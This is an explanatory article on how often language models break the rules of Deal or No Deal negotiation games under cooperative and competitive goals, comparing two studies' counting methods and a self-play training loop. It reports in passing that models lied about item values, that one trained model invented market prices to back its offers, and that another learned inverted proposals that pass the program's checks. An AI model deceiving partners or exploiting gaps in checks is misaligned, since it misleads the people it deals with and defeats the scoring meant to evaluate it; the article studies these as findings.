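# Rule compliance of language models in cooperative and competitive negotiation games

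## The games, their rules and how violations are counted

A negotiation game is a small bargaining problem with fixed rules. Two players divide some objects or agree on a price, usually after discussing it, and each gets a numerical score for how good the deal was for them. AI researchers use these games to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give the model the rules in written instructions, called the prompt. The model replies in writing, and an ordinary computer program reads each reply, passes it to the other player and calculates the final scores.

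The program that runs the game accepts only answers of a certain form. Models sometimes send a proposal without its brackets, claim three balls from a pool of two, or chat when only a proposal is allowed. An output that the program rejects because of its format, its timing or an impossible item count is a rule error. In a few experiments, the same models have played the same game under two different goals, once for a joint score and once for each player's own. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, found rule errors in 56% of the joint-score games and 14% of the own-score games that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played. When Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues tested newer models in 2025, in *The Price of Thought*, an average of 8% of games failed because of rule violations under each goal. These findings seem to conflict, but how far they do depends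 on details of the rules and of how violations were counted.

### How a game runs

Both teams used versions of Deal or No Deal, a game that Lewis, Yarats and colleagues developed in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) from an earlier, spoken bargaining task. A game starts with a pool of five to seven objects of three types (books, hats and balls) that both players can see. Each player also gets a private list of how many points one book, one hat and one ball are worth to that player. These values are random within three limits: the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, every type of item is worth something to at least one of them, and some items are worth something to both. The players therefore cannot both get 10 points.

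The two players take turns writing messages in ordinary language. When one declares a deal, the talking stops and each player privately enters its terms. If the entries match, each player scores the value of the items they receive; otherwise both score zero. After ten turns the players may also give up, in which case both score zero.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 of these dialogues from paid crowd workers, and the pairs agreed in 80.1% of them. So about one human pair in five left with nothing, because they gave up or because their entries differed. (That figure may undersell people a little. The workers earned 15 cents a dialogue and a bonus only for a perfect score, and Liao and colleagues found that this pay scheme encouraged people to finish as fast as possible.)

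The 2017 negotiating program, a small neural network that learned from these dialogues, could not claim an item that did not exist. At the end of the conversation, the software considered every way of giving each item to exactly one player and picked the division to which the network assigned the highest probability. Two copies could still pick different divisions, and copies of the basic version agreed in 87.9% of games. A modern language model usually plays without this restriction. It writes its proposal as free text, which goes directly to the program that enforces the rules.

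The later versions also changed the game slightly. In the one that Liao and colleagues built, either player can end the conversation by submitting a private proposal that lists only the items that player wants. The other player must then submit a proposal too, and neither can send another message. Hakimov and colleagues kept that sequence but drew three to five item types per game from a list of 100 common nouns, and allowed each player at most five messages before a proposal was due. In both studies, most or all games were self-play, meaning that copies of the same model played both sides.

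### One deal under three objectives

What makes the game useful here is that a researcher can change what the players are trying to achieve and leave everything else alone. Write X for the points that player 1's items are worth to player 1, and Y for the points that player 2's items are worth to player 2. Liao and colleagues define the players' rewards as

R1 = X + λY and R2 = Y + λX,

where λ is a number between −1 and 1. It sets how much each player cares about the other's points. With λ = 0 the other player's points count for nothing, and this is the original, semi-competitive game: the players want different things, but without a deal they both get zero. With λ = 1 both players receive the same total, which makes the game cooperative. With λ = −1 each player's reward is the lead over the other. One player's gain is then exactly the other's loss, and the game is strictly competitive. Values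 in between would give mixtures, though the experiments used only these three.

In an example from Hakimov and colleagues, the pool holds 1 book, 2 hats and 2 balls. To player A, the book is worth 0 points, each hat 1 and each ball 4. To player B, the book is worth 6, each hat 1 and each ball 1. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. The players talk and agree that A takes one hat and both balls, while B takes the book and the other hat. A's items are worth 1 + 8 = 9 points to A, and B's are worth 6 + 1 = 7 to B.

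| Objective | λ | A's reward | B's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | 1 | 9 + 7 = 16 | 7 + 9 = 16 |
| Semi-competitive | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Strictly competitive | −1 | 9 − 7 = 2 | 7 − 9 = −2 |

The deal is Pareto-optimal, meaning neither player can get more unless the other gets less. It also reaches the highest joint total possible with this pool, since the book and the balls go to whoever values them more and the hats are worth the same to both. Moving B's hat to A would not change the cooperative score, because the total would still be 16. In the semi-competitive game, A would gain a point and B would lose one. In the strictly competitive game, A's lead would double to 4.

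In the last row of the table, player B gets −2 from the deal in the strictly competitive game. A failed deal gives both players zero under every objective, so player B should prefer no deal. The two rewards in this game always cancel out, so any deal that puts one player ahead gives the other a reason to make it fail. This complicates counting errors, because a proposal that looks like a mistake may be the best move available. Under the other two objectives, a failed game never gives a higher reward than a deal, so the cooperative and semi-competitive versions are the cleaner pair to compare.

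### Kinds of violation

Liao and colleagues' program checks for seven errors. Four concern form: an output without the opening tag that marks it as a message or a proposal, an output with more than one tag, a proposal that lists the items out of order, and a proposal with more than three item counts. Two concern timing: a proposal before anyone has sent a message, and a message after the other player has proposed. The seventh is a proposal that claims more of an item than the pool contains.

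These seven do not cover everything that can go wrong. Take the deal from the example, in its semi-competitive version, and alter what the players submit:

| What the players submit | Kind of failure | Liao and colleagues | Hakimov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 1 hat, 2 balls. B: 1 book, 1 hat | None | 9 and 7 | 9 and 7 |
| A as agreed. B writes a friendly sentence where a formatted list is due | Format error | Correction, new attempt | Game aborted |
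| A claims 1 hat and 3 balls | Impossible proposal | Correction, new attempt | Game aborted |
| The players never settled the hats. A: 2 hats, 2 balls. B: 1 book, 1 hat | Conflicting proposals | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A claims B's share, 1 book and 1 hat. B as agreed | Wrong proposal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A as agreed. B claims only the book | Wrong proposal, one hat unclaimed | 0 and 0 | 9 and 6 |

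The program can reject the format error from the output alone, but it also needs the pool to reject the impossible proposal. Both are rule errors. Conflicting proposals are different because each is legal alone, but together they claim three hats from a pool of two.

A wrong proposal is a legal proposal that differs from the division the player has just agreed to. It is harder to catch because finding it requires reading the conversation, which the game program does not do. It usually leads to conflicting proposals and a score of zero. But if A submits B's share and B submits A's, the items still add up, so the program accepts the proposals and awards 1 point to A and 3 to B.

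Hakimov and colleagues report a semi-competitive game in German between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The pool held four magnets, a shovel and a flower. Player A offered B all the magnets and asked for the shovel and the flower, which would have given A the full 10 points and B 4. B accepted. A then submitted a proposal claiming the four magnets, which were worthless to A, and B submitted one claiming every item in the pool. A seems to have written down its partner's share instead of its own. B's claim matches nothing in the conversation. Both proposals were correctly formatted and stayed within the pool, so the game counts as having no rule errors.

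In price bargaining, a player can make a similar mistake by offering a price beyond its own reservation value, which is the worst price it can accept without a loss.

### Why the published rates do not line up

The most basic difference in how violations are counted is the unit. A rate per game is the share of games with at least one error, so it rises with the number of outputs in a game even if the error rate per output stays the same. Suppose a model gets 2% of its outputs wrong, independently each time. About 10% of games with 5 outputs will contain an error, and about 33% of games with 20. The rate per output would be 2% in both cases.

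Liao and colleagues' 14% and 56% are shares of games, but they also report a rate per message. They had a stronger model, GPT-4, read the conversations and mark every message in which a player lied about an item's value, made an impossible proposal or contradicted what the players had agreed. (The researchers labelled 100 messages by hand and matched GPT-4 on 92% of them.) Before any training, GPT-3.5 had such a fault in 27% of its messages in the semi-competitive game and 24% in the cooperative one. These rates are close, whereas the per-game rates differ fourfold. The change of unit may explain part of this, but the two measures also count different faults. For example, lying about the value of a hat breaks no rule of the game, and GPT-4's list doesn't include missing tags.

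After an error, Liao and colleagues re-prompt the model, which means that the program tells it what it did wrong and lets it try again. The game aborts only after five faulty outputs in a row, and both players then get zero points. Hakimov and colleagues give no second chance in Deal or No Deal. A model that botched its final proposal 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, would lose 30% of its games at that step with immediate aborts, but only about a quarter of one percent (0.3 to the fifth power) with five attempts. Real failures are probably not independent, since a model that misreads the instruction once may misread the correction too. Still, an abort rate measures whether the model gets things right the first time only when there is no re-prompting; otherwise it mostly measures whether the model can recover.

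The 8% of aborted games in the newer study corresponds to the 14% and 56% of games *with an error* in the older one, because both studies count a game as soon as one output fails a check.

Even then, the checks differ. Nvidia's small Nemotron model nearly always opened with a proposal and never talked to its partner. Hakimov and colleagues treat this as legal but unwise, and the game continues. Liao and colleagues' program would have rejected nearly all of these openings as timing errors.

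The two studies also have different rules for unclaimed items (last row of the table above). Liao and colleagues require the two proposals to add up to the whole pool, and they warn players in the prompt not to leave anything unclaimed. If the players forget one hat, the deal is void. Hakimov and colleagues only require that there be enough items to satisfy both proposals, so players who forget a hat miss a point but still have a deal. Neither group calls an unclaimed item a rule error, but the difference affects the agreement rate, the share of games that end in compatible proposals. Liao and colleagues also calculate that rate over all games, including aborted ones, while Hakimov and colleagues exclude aborted games.

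### Following the rules and playing well

Hakimov and colleagues ran their games in a framework that Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues built at the University of Potsdam and described in *clembench* (2023). It measures how well models follow the rules separately from how well they play. A scripted referee, the Game Master, checks the form of every move. The first measure, "% Played", is the share of games that are completed rather than aborted. The second, the quality score, rates how well the players did on a scale from 0 to 100 and covers only completed games. For each game, the framework can also record the number of requests to which the model gave an invalid answer and the share to which it gave a valid one.

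A model can follow the rules more often than another and still play worse. In a game where one player describes a simple picture for the other to redraw, Chalamalasetti and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 completed 97.5% of games and GPT-4 only 77.5%. GPT-4 tended to write out several turns at once, which the Game Master does not allow. In completed games, however, GPT-4's drawings scored 89 for quality and GPT-3.5's scored 60. "% Played" also depends on how much the Game Master re-prompts. In another of the games, repeating the question with a general request to answer carefully was sometimes enough to correct a model that had just used the wrong format. The amount of re-prompting varies between games, even within a single study. In a tile-moving game called Clean Up, Hakimov and colleagues let players try again after an invalid move, but with a penalty.

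For their headline figure, the clemscore, Chalamalasetti and colleagues multiply the two measures. For a single game,

clemscore = (% Played × quality score) / 100.

A model that aborts half its games and plays the rest perfectly gets the same score, 50, as a model that never breaks a rule and reaches a quality of 50.

In the semi-competitive version of Deal or No Deal, Hakimov and colleagues measure the quality of a deal by taking the largest gain one player could still have made without lowering the other's score, dividing it by the highest score any single player could reach, and subtracting the result from 1. On a 100-point scale, a Pareto-optimal deal gets 100 and a failed deal gets 0. In English, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, without reasoning, had a clemscore of 38, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with reasoning, had 40. Each reached 8 deals in 20 games, but they failed mostly for different reasons.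 Llama lost 9 games to bad syntax and 3 to conflicting proposals, while GPT-OSS lost 1 to bad syntax and 11 to conflicting proposals.

| | % Played | Quality score | Clemscore | Deals | Conflicting | Aborted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B, reasoning off | 55 | 69 | 38 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning on | 95 | 42 | 40 | 8 | 11 | 1 |

Only the "% Played" column shows whether models follow the rules. The clemscore does not show this, and neither does the agreement rate, which excludes aborted games. Among the games that were not aborted, Llama reached a deal in 8 of 11 (73%) and GPT-OSS in 8 of 19 (42%).

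### What a change of goal should leave alone

The rules about tags, turns and item counts are the same for every value of λ, so only the goal changes between the cooperative and semi-competitive games. A model that has learned to apply the rules regardless of its goal should therefore make rule errors at the same rate in both games. If the rate differs, the goal has some influence on how the model handles rules that have nothing to do with it.

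"Responding to payoffs" can mean two things here. A model that is only prompted never receives any points. λ appears only in a sentence or two of its instructions, so any difference in its behaviour between the games is a response to those words. When researchers train a model on the games that scored well, the payoffs determine which behaviour it learns from, and they can shape its habits even if it never represents them as a goal.

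In 2024, GPT-3.5 had higher error rates in the cooperative game than in the semi-competitive one, even though more was at stake. In the example, A loses 16 points if the game is aborted under the cooperative objective and 9 under the semi-competitive one. This makes it hard to read the error rates as a sensible reaction to incentives.

Equal violation rates in the two games are weaker evidence than they appear, because if a model almost never breaks a rule, its rates can hardly differ, whatever the reason for its compliance. The rates are also imprecise because the samples are small. Hakimov and colleagues ran 20 games per model, version and language, so one aborted game shifts a rate by 5 percentage points.

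A difference in violation rates between cooperative and competitive games is hard to attribute to the goal, because the goal is rarely the only thing that changes. Hakimov and colleagues came close to isolating it, with two prompts that differ only in the sentence stating the goal. The semi-competitive prompt of Liao and colleagues also tells players to push back on suggestions that would leave them with too few points, an instruction with no obvious place in a cooperative game. Wording alone can matter a good deal. When Liao and colleagues tried ten alternative versions of each prompt, GPT-3.5's average score ranged from 0.18 to 0.52 in the semi-competitive game and from 0.25 to 1.17 in the cooperative one. Those are scores, not error rates, but rewording might well change how often a model breaks the rules too.

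Conversation length could also affect the number of violations per game. Players who share a score have a reason to exchange everything they know, and each extra message is another chance to make an error. Liao and colleagues found that dialogue lengths diverged as they trained their models, with longer dialogues in the cooperative game than in the semi-competitive one.

The partner also affects how often a model reaches a valid agreement. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached one with a copy of itself in 6.8% of games under either objective. With human partners, it did so in 13.3% of semi-competitive games and 32.7% of cooperative games, where people had a reason to help and sometimes suggested what the model should propose. The model thus looked more competent in the cooperative game because the goal had changed how its partner behaved. The partner can still affect the result in self-play, since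 both copies receive the new goal and an error by one may be a reaction to a strange message from the other.

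## GPT-3.5 in 2024: more rule errors in the cooperative game

The figures of 14% and 56% come from a short passage in a paper by Liao and colleagues. The paper mainly tests whether a language model gets better at Deal or No Deal by playing copies of itself and training on its more successful games. To explain why their model improved, they counted how often it broke the rules before and after training. Before training, the model had only a prompt to guide it.

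Liao and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which is very old by 2026 standards, because it was the most capable model that the public could train further at the time. They also tried Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, which anyone can download, but these models scored above zero too rarely to learn from their own games. They presented the work in December 2024 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

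The prompt explained the rules and gave templates for messages and proposals, but included no example games. In early trials, models had copied the negotiating style of any example they saw, including revealing their item values when this didn't help them. Leaving out examples avoided that problem but probably also raised the error rate, since a sample game would have shown GPT-3.5 a correct sequence of outputs.

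| GPT-3.5 before training | Semi-competitive | Cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games with at least one rule error | 14% | 56% |
| Games aborted after five errors in a row | 1% | 22% |
| Games ending in agreement | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Games ending in a Pareto-optimal deal | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Messages that GPT-4 marked as inconsistent | 27% | 24% |
| Agreement with a human partner | 13.3% | 32.7% |
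| Mean score with a human partner | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The self-play percentages are consistent with a sample of 500 games per objective, the number the team ran in each round of training. In a sample of that size, 6.8% is 34 games.

### What the program rejects and how it replies

Each of the seven errors has its own correction message.

| Rejected output | What the correction tells the model |
| --- | --- |
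| No opening tag | Begin with the message tag or the proposal tag |
| More than one tag | Use no tag after the first; send a single message that begins with the message tag |
| A proposal before any message | Discuss the division first |
| A message after the other player's proposal | Send a proposal, beginning with the proposal tag |
| Items out of order | List books, then hats, then balls |
| More than three item counts | Give counts for books, hats and balls only |
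| A count larger than the pool | Some counts are greater than the number of items available |

The semi-competitive prompt does not state all of these rules outright. It states that players can either send a message or submit a proposal on each turn, which implies that they can't do both. The order of the items appears only in the templates and examples. The prompt never directly states that a player must answer a proposal with a proposal. The closest it comes is a remark about "ending the discussion with a proposal", and Liao and colleagues write that the program enforces the rule through the correction message. GPT-3.5 could therefore commit some of these errors without ignoring any explicit instruction, and for those errors the count partly measures how well the model guessed a rule.

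In Hakimov and colleagues' version, when one player makes a proposal, the program instead notifies the other player that a proposal has come in and that it must now submit its own.

### Why more aborts did not mean fewer deals

GPT-3.5 made errors more often in the cooperative game than in the semi-competitive one, and corrections worked less often. Of every 100 semi-competitive games, 14 contained an error and 1 aborted, so GPT-3.5 recovered in 13 of the 14. Recovery here means that the game reached its normal end, with or without a deal. Of every 100 cooperative games, 56 contained an error and 22 aborted, so it recovered in 34 of the 56.

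A game aborts if the four attempts after a first error also fail. If retries failed independently, each would have to fail about 52% of the time for 14 semi-competitive games with errors to produce 1 abort (0.52 to the fourth power is about 0.07), and about 79% of the time for 56 cooperative games with errors to produce 22. These figures are approximate because a game can contain several runs of errors and the 1% abort rate is rounded. But even 52% is far above the error rate for ordinary outputs. If a semi-competitive game had ten outputs, a 14% error rate per game would mean that about 1.5% of outputs were wrong. Errors therefore came in runs, which suggests that GPT-3.5 often either misunderstood the correction or made another error when following it.

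Both versions nevertheless ended in agreement in 6.8% of games, because rule errors were not the main obstacle to a deal. Nearly all the semi-competitive games ran to the end, but about 92% failed because the two proposals were incompatible. In the cooperative game, about 71% failed for that reason and another 22% aborted. Most of the aborted games would probably have failed anyway. Of the cooperative games that ran to the end, 8.7% produced a deal. At that rate, the aborted games would have added about two deals per 100 games played.

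Liao and colleagues likewise attribute the low scores mainly to proposals that did not match. They also observed that the model lost track of the game as the conversation went on, inventing items or changing the values of its own items. Two players that make these errors will rarely submit matching proposals, even if the program accepts every output.

The mean scores are not directly comparable, because the cooperative score credits each player with both players' points. Doubling the semi-competitive score of 0.4 gives a joint total of 0.8 per game, close to the cooperative 0.7, so GPT-3.5 did not earn more points for the pair when prompted to do so.

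The cooperative deals, however, were more often Pareto-optimal: about 85% were, compared with about a third of the semi-competitive ones. A Pareto-optimal deal can still have a low joint total. With the pool from the earlier example (1 book, 2 hats and 2 balls), giving everything to player B is Pareto-optimal, because B would lose points by giving up any item. But the joint total is then 10, while the best division gives 16. GPT-3.5's cooperative deals averaged about 10 joint points, so some may have been similarly lopsided.

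### GPT-4's check for inconsistent messages

Before training, Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to check players' messages for errors, and this measure does not show the fourfold gap. They gave GPT-4 the transcript of a game and told it to repeat each of one player's messages, analyze it step by step and flag it if the player had misstated an item's value, made an impossible proposal or contradicted what the players had agreed. GPT-4 flagged 27% of messages in the semi-competitive game and 24% in the cooperative one, a small difference in the opposite direction.

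GPT-4's labels matched the researchers' own 92% of the time. That is good enough to rule out a fourfold difference between the two rates, but not to tell which is higher, because the 8% disagreement is larger than the 3-point gap. The 92% is also slightly less impressive than it sounds, because if about a quarter of the labelled messages were faulty, an annotator who marked every message as correct would have matched about 75% of the time.

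This result also suggests that the additional errors in the cooperative game were more likely faults of form or timing, such as a second tag or a message sent too late, than impossible proposals. Impossible proposals are the only fault that both GPT-4 and the game program looked for. Every 100 cooperative games contained at least 144 rejected outputs, with at least five in each of the 22 aborted games and at least one in each of the 34 that recovered. The corresponding minimum for 100 semi-competitive games is 18. If most of the additional errors had been impossible proposals, GPT-4 should have marked noticeably more messages in the cooperative game, but it marked slightly fewer.

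This inference depends on GPT-4 having seen the rejected outputs. If the program removed them from the transcripts, the 24% doesn't cover them. A count of errors by type would show whether the inference is correct, but the paper doesn't give one. It names only two typical errors, invalid proposals and outputs that combine a message with a proposal.

### Play with human partners

Liao and colleagues recruited paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk as the human partners. The paper attributes the higher agreement rate in the cooperative game to guidance from these workers, who it says had more reason in that game to steer the model around its usual mistakes.

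The workers' pay makes this explanation easier to assess. They earned 20 cents per point in the semi-competitive game and 10 cents per point in the cooperative one, where scores are about twice as high, so a deal was worth roughly the same to them in either game. A failed deal earned them no points in either, so even a selfish player had a reason to make sure the model submitted a matching proposal. But players lost less by giving way in the cooperative game. When the model wanted an item, or seemed confused about who was getting it, the person could let the model have it and lose only the difference between the two players' values, rather than the item's full value as in the semi-competitive game.

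GPT-3.5 also made better cooperative deals with human partners than with a copy of itself. With humans, a mean score of 4.6 at a 32.7% agreement rate works out to about 14 joint points per deal. The average was about 10 when it played a copy of itself, and the best possible average is 15.

The samples were small. The agreement rates of 13.3% in the semi-competitive game and 32.7% in the cooperative game are consistent with 6 deals in 45 games and 16 in 49. The difference between the two rates is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. In the semi-competitive game, the increase from 6.8% in self-play to 13.3% with people could easily be chance, which is compatible with the paper's view that human help mattered mainly in the cooperative game.

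These figures cannot show whether GPT-3.5 broke fewer rules with people than with a copy of itself, because they only record how games ended.

### What could have caused the gap

The 42-point difference between 14% and 56% is too large to be due to ordinary chance. With 500 games per objective, it is about 15 times its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to luck. Even with 50 games each, it would be almost 5 times the standard error.

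Longer conversations are a more plausible explanation and may have contributed, but they can't account for most of the gap. If the error rate per output had been the same in both games, a cooperative game would have needed about 5.4 times as many outputs to raise the share of games with errors from 14% to 56%. For example, if a semi-competitive game took 6 outputs, a cooperative one would have taken more than 30, which is implausibly long. That extra length would also have raised the abort rate only from 1% to about 5%, but the actual rate was 22%.

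The prompts could also explain the difference in rule errors. All the games under one objective used the same prompt, with only the items and values changed. The 500 games therefore measure precisely how GPT-3.5 behaved with two particular texts, but much less precisely how it responds to cooperation and competition in general. The paper includes the semi-competitive text, and the others are in its code release. Some differences between the prompts are unavoidable, since the semi-competitive prompt states the player's own score as the objective near the start and again in the last line. Its instruction to push back on poor offers could also matter. A player who objects to an offer has reason to send only a message, whereas one who likes the offer may want to accept it and submit a proposal at the same time.

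Liao and colleagues tried ten alternative versions of each prompt but checked only the scores, so their test doesn't settle whether wording caused the gap. Scores reveal little about rule errors here because most games failed for other reasons. By the estimate above, eliminating every abort would have raised the cooperative score only from 0.7 to about 0.9. Some of the ten wordings could therefore have halved the number of rule errors without visibly changing the scores.

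The correction messages can also trap a player in a loop. Suppose player A has submitted a proposal, and player B replies with thanks under the message tag and its own proposal under the proposal tag. The program finds two tags and returns an instruction to send a single message that begins with the message tag. If B does so, the program rejects the output again, because only a proposal may follow A's proposal. The next correction requires a proposal, and if B adds thanks under a second tag again, the cycle starts over. Five such outputs abort the game, even though B tried to follow every correction.

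This is a conjecture based on the wording of the corrections, and it assumes that the program checks for extra tags before it checks the timing. But it would explain several of the findings. Errors would be more common in the cooperative game if its prompt made GPT-3.5 more likely to confirm a deal while submitting it. Corrections would often fail because one of them leads to the next error. GPT-4 would detect no problem in the messages, since a polite sentence followed by the agreed items contains no contradiction. This sequence of errors could not occur in the experiments of Hakimov and colleagues, where the first invalid output ends the game, and they later found similar abort rates under both goals in newer models.

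If something like this happened, the goal changed the tone of GPT-3.5's replies, and the tone affected how often it broke the rules, without the model weighing the points at stake. Its errors in the cooperative game would then not show that it understood the rules less well there.

GPT-4's results also count against the idea that the cooperative version was simply harder to play. In a small test without training, it averaged 4.3 points in the semi-competitive game and 8.8 in the cooperative one, almost exactly double. A stronger model thus earned about the same joint total under either objective. (These are scores again, so they leave open whether GPT-4 made more errors in one game and then corrected them.)

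A fairly cheap experiment could separate these explanations. It would use the semi-competitive prompt for both games, change only the sentences about the score, and record which of the seven errors occurred. A second run with a reworded correction for extra tags would test for the trap. But there is little time left to test the original model. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 on October 23, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. The company says it may sometimes arrange dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date. Without such access, researchers will have to look for the cause in any surviving transcripts from 2024.

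## What training on game scores taught GPT-3.5

After Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on its own games, the share of self-play games containing rule errors fell below 1% under both objectives, from 14% in the semi-competitive game and 56% in the cooperative one. They selected the training games only by final score, so the model could have learned either the rules or just the behaviour that earned points, which look the same in most games.

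### The training loop

Researchers call the method filtered behaviour cloning, because the model learns to imitate a filtered selection of behaviour, in this case its own. Each round has four steps:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games. The copies differ only in their prompts, which contain each player's private item values.
2. Each game produces two records, one from each player's side, which makes 1,000 in all. Each record carries that player's score.
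3. The program averages the 1,000 scores and keeps the records that are above the average.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on those records, which makes it more likely to write what the players in them wrote.

The new model then plays the next 500 games. Liao and colleagues ran up to ten rounds, separately for each objective. They stopped there because scores tended to level off or fall in later rounds.

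The first filter was not very selective. Before training, the average score was 0.4 in the semi-competitive game and 0.7 in the cooperative one, so any record with at least 1 point was above average and passed. Only about 34 of the 500 games ended in a deal, which left at most 68 records to learn from. These records passed because the two proposals had matched, even if the deal was poor. By the end of training, the averages had risen to about 5.8 and 12.1, respectively. A record then needed at least 6 or 13 points to pass, so the quality of the deal mattered much more.

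The average score was above zero under both objectives, so games that scored zero, because of either an abort or conflicting proposals, could not enter the training data. The filter did not check for errors directly, so a player could produce four faulty outputs in a row and recover on the next attempt, and the game would still pass if the deal was good enough. But games with fewer errors were less likely to abort, which made them more likely to become training examples under either objective.

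The method was also sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how strongly each round changes the model. At OpenAI's default setting, the model got much worse. The reported runs used four times the default rate.

### Results by objective

| GPT-3.5 after training | Semi-competitive | Cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games with at least one rule error | under 1% | under 1% |
| Mean score | 5.8 | 12.1 |
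| Games ending in agreement | 96.4% | 91.0% |
| Games ending in a Pareto-optimal deal | 46.0% | 89.6% |
| Messages that GPT-4 marked as inconsistent | 6% | 4% |
| Mean score with a human partner | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| Agreement with a human partner | 76.5% | 64.0% |
| Pareto-optimal deals with a human partner | 49.0% | 38.0% |

The model did worse with people than with its own copy, particularly in the cooperative game. Liao and colleagues attribute part of this to human error, because some people did not read very long messages to the end and then submitted a proposal that didn't fit. The length of the model's messages could be equally to blame. The agreement rates are consistent with 39 deals in 51 semi-competitive games and 32 in 50 cooperative ones. The human samples are again small, and a difference of that size could be chance.

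The share of inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6% in the semi-competitive game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. Some of the remaining cases may be GPT-4's labelling mistakes. Liao and colleagues note that earlier work found more lying after self-play, and that sending mostly honest messages seems to work even when the players' interests partly conflict. But the untrained GPT-3.5 often lost track of its own item values, so much of the improvement may have come from keeping better track of the game rather than from greater honesty.

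Conversations became shorter in the semi-competitive game and longer in the cooperative one, so the error rate per output in the cooperative game must have fallen even more than the rate per game.

### More deals or better deals

Liao and colleagues argue that the model learned to follow the instructions and stop inventing items, but not to bargain. Their main evidence is the correlation between the number of training rounds a model had completed and its score in a semi-competitive game. With human partners, the correlation was 0.29 over all games, but it fell to −0.04 when they removed the games that ended without a deal. More training therefore made a deal with a person more likely, but did not raise the model's score when a deal was reached.

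This result rules out a large improvement in bargaining, but there were too few human games to rule out a small one. If the 1,175 human dialogues were spread evenly over the models tested, about 300 of them went into this calculation, and perhaps 200 of those ended in a deal. With 200 deals, a measured correlation of −0.04 is compatible with true values between about −0.18 and 0.10.

In self-play, the correlation was 0.44 over all games and 0.34 after removing failed games, so deals between copies of the model did get better for the players. Liao and colleagues discount this improvement because it did not carry over to games with people. Dividing each mean score by the agreement rate gives a rough check that also covers the cooperative game, for which they do not report a correlation.

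| Average points per deal | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-competitive, self-play | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Semi-competitive, human partner | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Cooperative, self-play | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| Cooperative, human partner | 14.1 | 13.6 |

In the semi-competitive game, nearly all of the fourteenfold rise in the self-play score came from reaching more deals. The table doesn't show the improvement in points per deal that the correlation of 0.34 implies, but the figure of 5.9 points is imprecise. It comes from about 34 deals and a mean score rounded to 0.4, and rounding alone could put it between 5.1 and 6.6. The correlation mostly reflects the later rounds, which had far more deals. Points per deal may have been lower after the first round and then risen.

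The cooperative game fits the argument less well. A random division of the items would give each player half the value of the pool on average, or 10 points jointly. The untrained model's deals were worth about that much, but after training they were worth about 13.3, out of a best possible average of 15. The score and the agreement rate may come from different rounds, but even if every game had ended in a deal, the average deal would still have been worth 12.1. Copies of the model had become better at giving items to the player who valued them more.

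Liao and colleagues often saw cooperative players tell each other exactly what each item was worth to them. The rules don't require this, but it is the obvious way to find the best division. The researchers suspect that in the semi-competitive game, long arguments tended to go off track and end without a deal, so the filter removed them. The model's vocabulary also shrank in that game as its dialogues became more alike. The objective therefore influenced how the model negotiated, even though the model ended up following the rules equally well in both games.

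The filter may explain why only the cooperative deals improved so clearly. Suppose player B gets the whole pool. In the semi-competitive game, B scores 10 and A scores 0, so B's record passes easily and the model learns from a lopsided win. In the cooperative game, both players score 10, which is below the later average of about 12, so neither record passes. Late in training, a cooperative record could pass only if the pair had found a fairly efficient division. This is consistent with the trained model's self-play results, where about 98% of cooperative deals were Pareto-optimal, compared with 48% of semi-competitive ones.

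With people, cooperative deals were already worth about 14 points before training, which left little room for improvement, and they stayed near that level.

Another experiment by Liao and colleagues supports their view that the model mainly needed to learn how to complete a game. They fine-tuned the original GPT-3.5 on about 300 successful games played by others. Training on GPT-4's games raised the self-play score to 5.5 in the semi-competitive version and 11.3 in the cooperative one. Training on human dialogues from the 2017 study, which exist only for the semi-competitive game, raised it to 5.3. A few hundred examples therefore raised scores nearly as much as ten rounds of self-play. GPT-3.5 also overtook GPT-4, which averaged 4.3 and 8.8, probably because it was trained only on the games in which GPT-4 reached a deal. Adding self-play training helped for one or two more rounds before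 scores began to fall.

More recent work on other games shows a similar pattern. Huq and Madhyastha (2026), in *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, on recorded dialogue games from an environment that Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues presented in *Playpen* (2025). In the first stage, the model imitated only complete, successful games. The share of games it played to the end rose from 28.57% to 85.60%, while its average quality score in those games rose from 41.70 to 53.46. Two later stages used individual moves as training examples, with more weight on clean and concise ones, and added a small number of corrected mistakes. Quality then reached 68.57, but the share of completed games hardly changed. Imitating whole successful games thus taught this model mostly how to take part, although it improved its play somewhat as well. (These are results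 from single training runs.)

Training can also change how a model bargains in Deal or No Deal. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small model that tended to give in once the other player rejected its first proposal. After reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward, it held on to the items it valued most and conceded the less valuable ones. In another game, about second-hand goods, the training also taught the model to make up market prices to support its offers. GPT-3.5's failure to become a better negotiator with people may therefore be due more to filtered imitation, or to GPT-3.5 itself, than to limits on what the game can teach.

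### Submitting the other player's share

Training went badly in the strictly competitive game, where the average score is always zero. Few games gave anyone a positive score, so Liao and colleagues loosened the filter to keep tied deals as well. As training went on, copies of the model agreed with each other increasingly often, but the model did not improve against GPT-4 in the 100 games played after each round. In preliminary games with people, it failed to reach agreement roughly 95% of the time.

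The researchers read the games and found that the model had learned to submit the items the *other* player should receive. The semi-competitive prompt tells players to enter their own item counts and gives an example. An inverted proposal violates that instruction, but it contains nothing the program can reject.

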